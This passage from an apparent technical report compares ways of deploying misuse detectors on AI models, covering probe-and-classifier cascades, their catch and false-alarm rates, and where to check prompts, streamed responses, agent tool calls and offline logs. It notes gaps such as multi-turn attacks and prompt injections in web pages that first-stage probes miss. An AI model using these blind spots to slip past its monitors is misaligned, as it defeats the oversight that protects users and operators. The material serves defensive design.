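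A cascade makes the opposite trade, missing more attacks in order to block fewer harmless conversations. If a loosely set first stage escalates 95% of attacks and 5% of harmless conversations, and the second stage blocks 90% of the escalated attacks and 1% of the escalated harmless conversations, the cascade blocks 85.5% of all attacks and 0.05% of all harmless conversations.

| Arrangement | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations interrupted |
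|---|---|---|
| Prompt-stage probe alone | 72% | 1% |
| Either detector can block | 97.2% | 1.99% |
| First stage escalates, second decides | 85.5% | 0.05% |

The last row's false positive rate is similar to Anthropic's production figures. In production, the probe escalated 5.5% of traffic and the system refused 0.05%, so about one in 110 escalated exchanges ended in a refusal. The cascade can't catch attacks that its first stage misses, so with the 72% probe in that role, it could catch at most 72% of attacks.

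A service should accept more false alarms when the danger is greater. For cybersecurity requests, Anthropic uses what it calls a safety margin, which blocks some harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the margin is wider for this model because it is better at cyberattacks, and that Anthropic's classifiers will continue to block some benign work.

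### Choosing by use

Whether a system should read the prompt, the response or both depends on when harm can occur and how long the user can wait. Most of the evidence comes from chat, so the recommendations for other uses rely more on inference.

| Use | What to read | Main reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual answers | The prompt, then the complete answer before release | The answer may end before a streaming detector fires | Inference |
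| Long streamed text | The prompt and response together, throughout generation | The prompt can explain a disguised answer, and an early stop withholds the rest | Red-team tests of whole systems, which don't isolate the benefit of reading both |
| Agents with tools | The request, each tool result, and each complete tool call before it runs | The service may be unable to undo an action | Inference |
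| Offline review | The whole exchange, with a stronger classifier | Nobody is waiting for the answer | Measured on prompts, inferred for responses |

Waiting to check a complete short answer usually adds less than a second of delay. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) recommends flagging medical, legal and financial questions before the first token, but it studied probes for false answers, not misuse. For short answers, a prompt check is most useful when the request is undisguised. Checking the complete answer covers requests whose purpose becomes clear only in the reply.

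The Anthropic design has the strongest evidence for long text. A probe can score the whole exchange with almost no extra compute and trigger a text classifier when the score rises. NeuralTrust, a security company, reports that Claude Opus 5's cyber safeguards use the same two-stage design. A short buffer can keep the user from seeing some or all of the harmful text, though the red-team studies didn't test buffers. A service that can't access the model's activations would need a text classifier for both stages.

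The first request an agent receives is a poor guide to what it will do later. After a system has checked the user's request, the agent may read a web page that contains a prompt injection. Attacks can also develop over several turns, and the Gemini probes missed many of these. The probes in *Prompted to Discriminate* are meant for agents but were tested only on single-turn chat prompts, and the paper describes their use on tool calls as a conjecture. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that the classifiers on its production models would have added a missing layer of defence, but this is also an expectation rather than a test result.

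Offline review can identify accounts that keep attacking and supply new training examples, though it happens too late to stop the response it examines. Anthropic lists offline monitoring among its safeguards for Claude Fable 5. Because no user is waiting for the result, a service can use a slower, more accurate classifier. Flash outperformed the Gemini probe on stories and long conversations, which suggests that such a classifier would catch more. The service should still score the response at many points, because a single check at the end can miss harm earlier in the answer, as SafeProbing's final check did.
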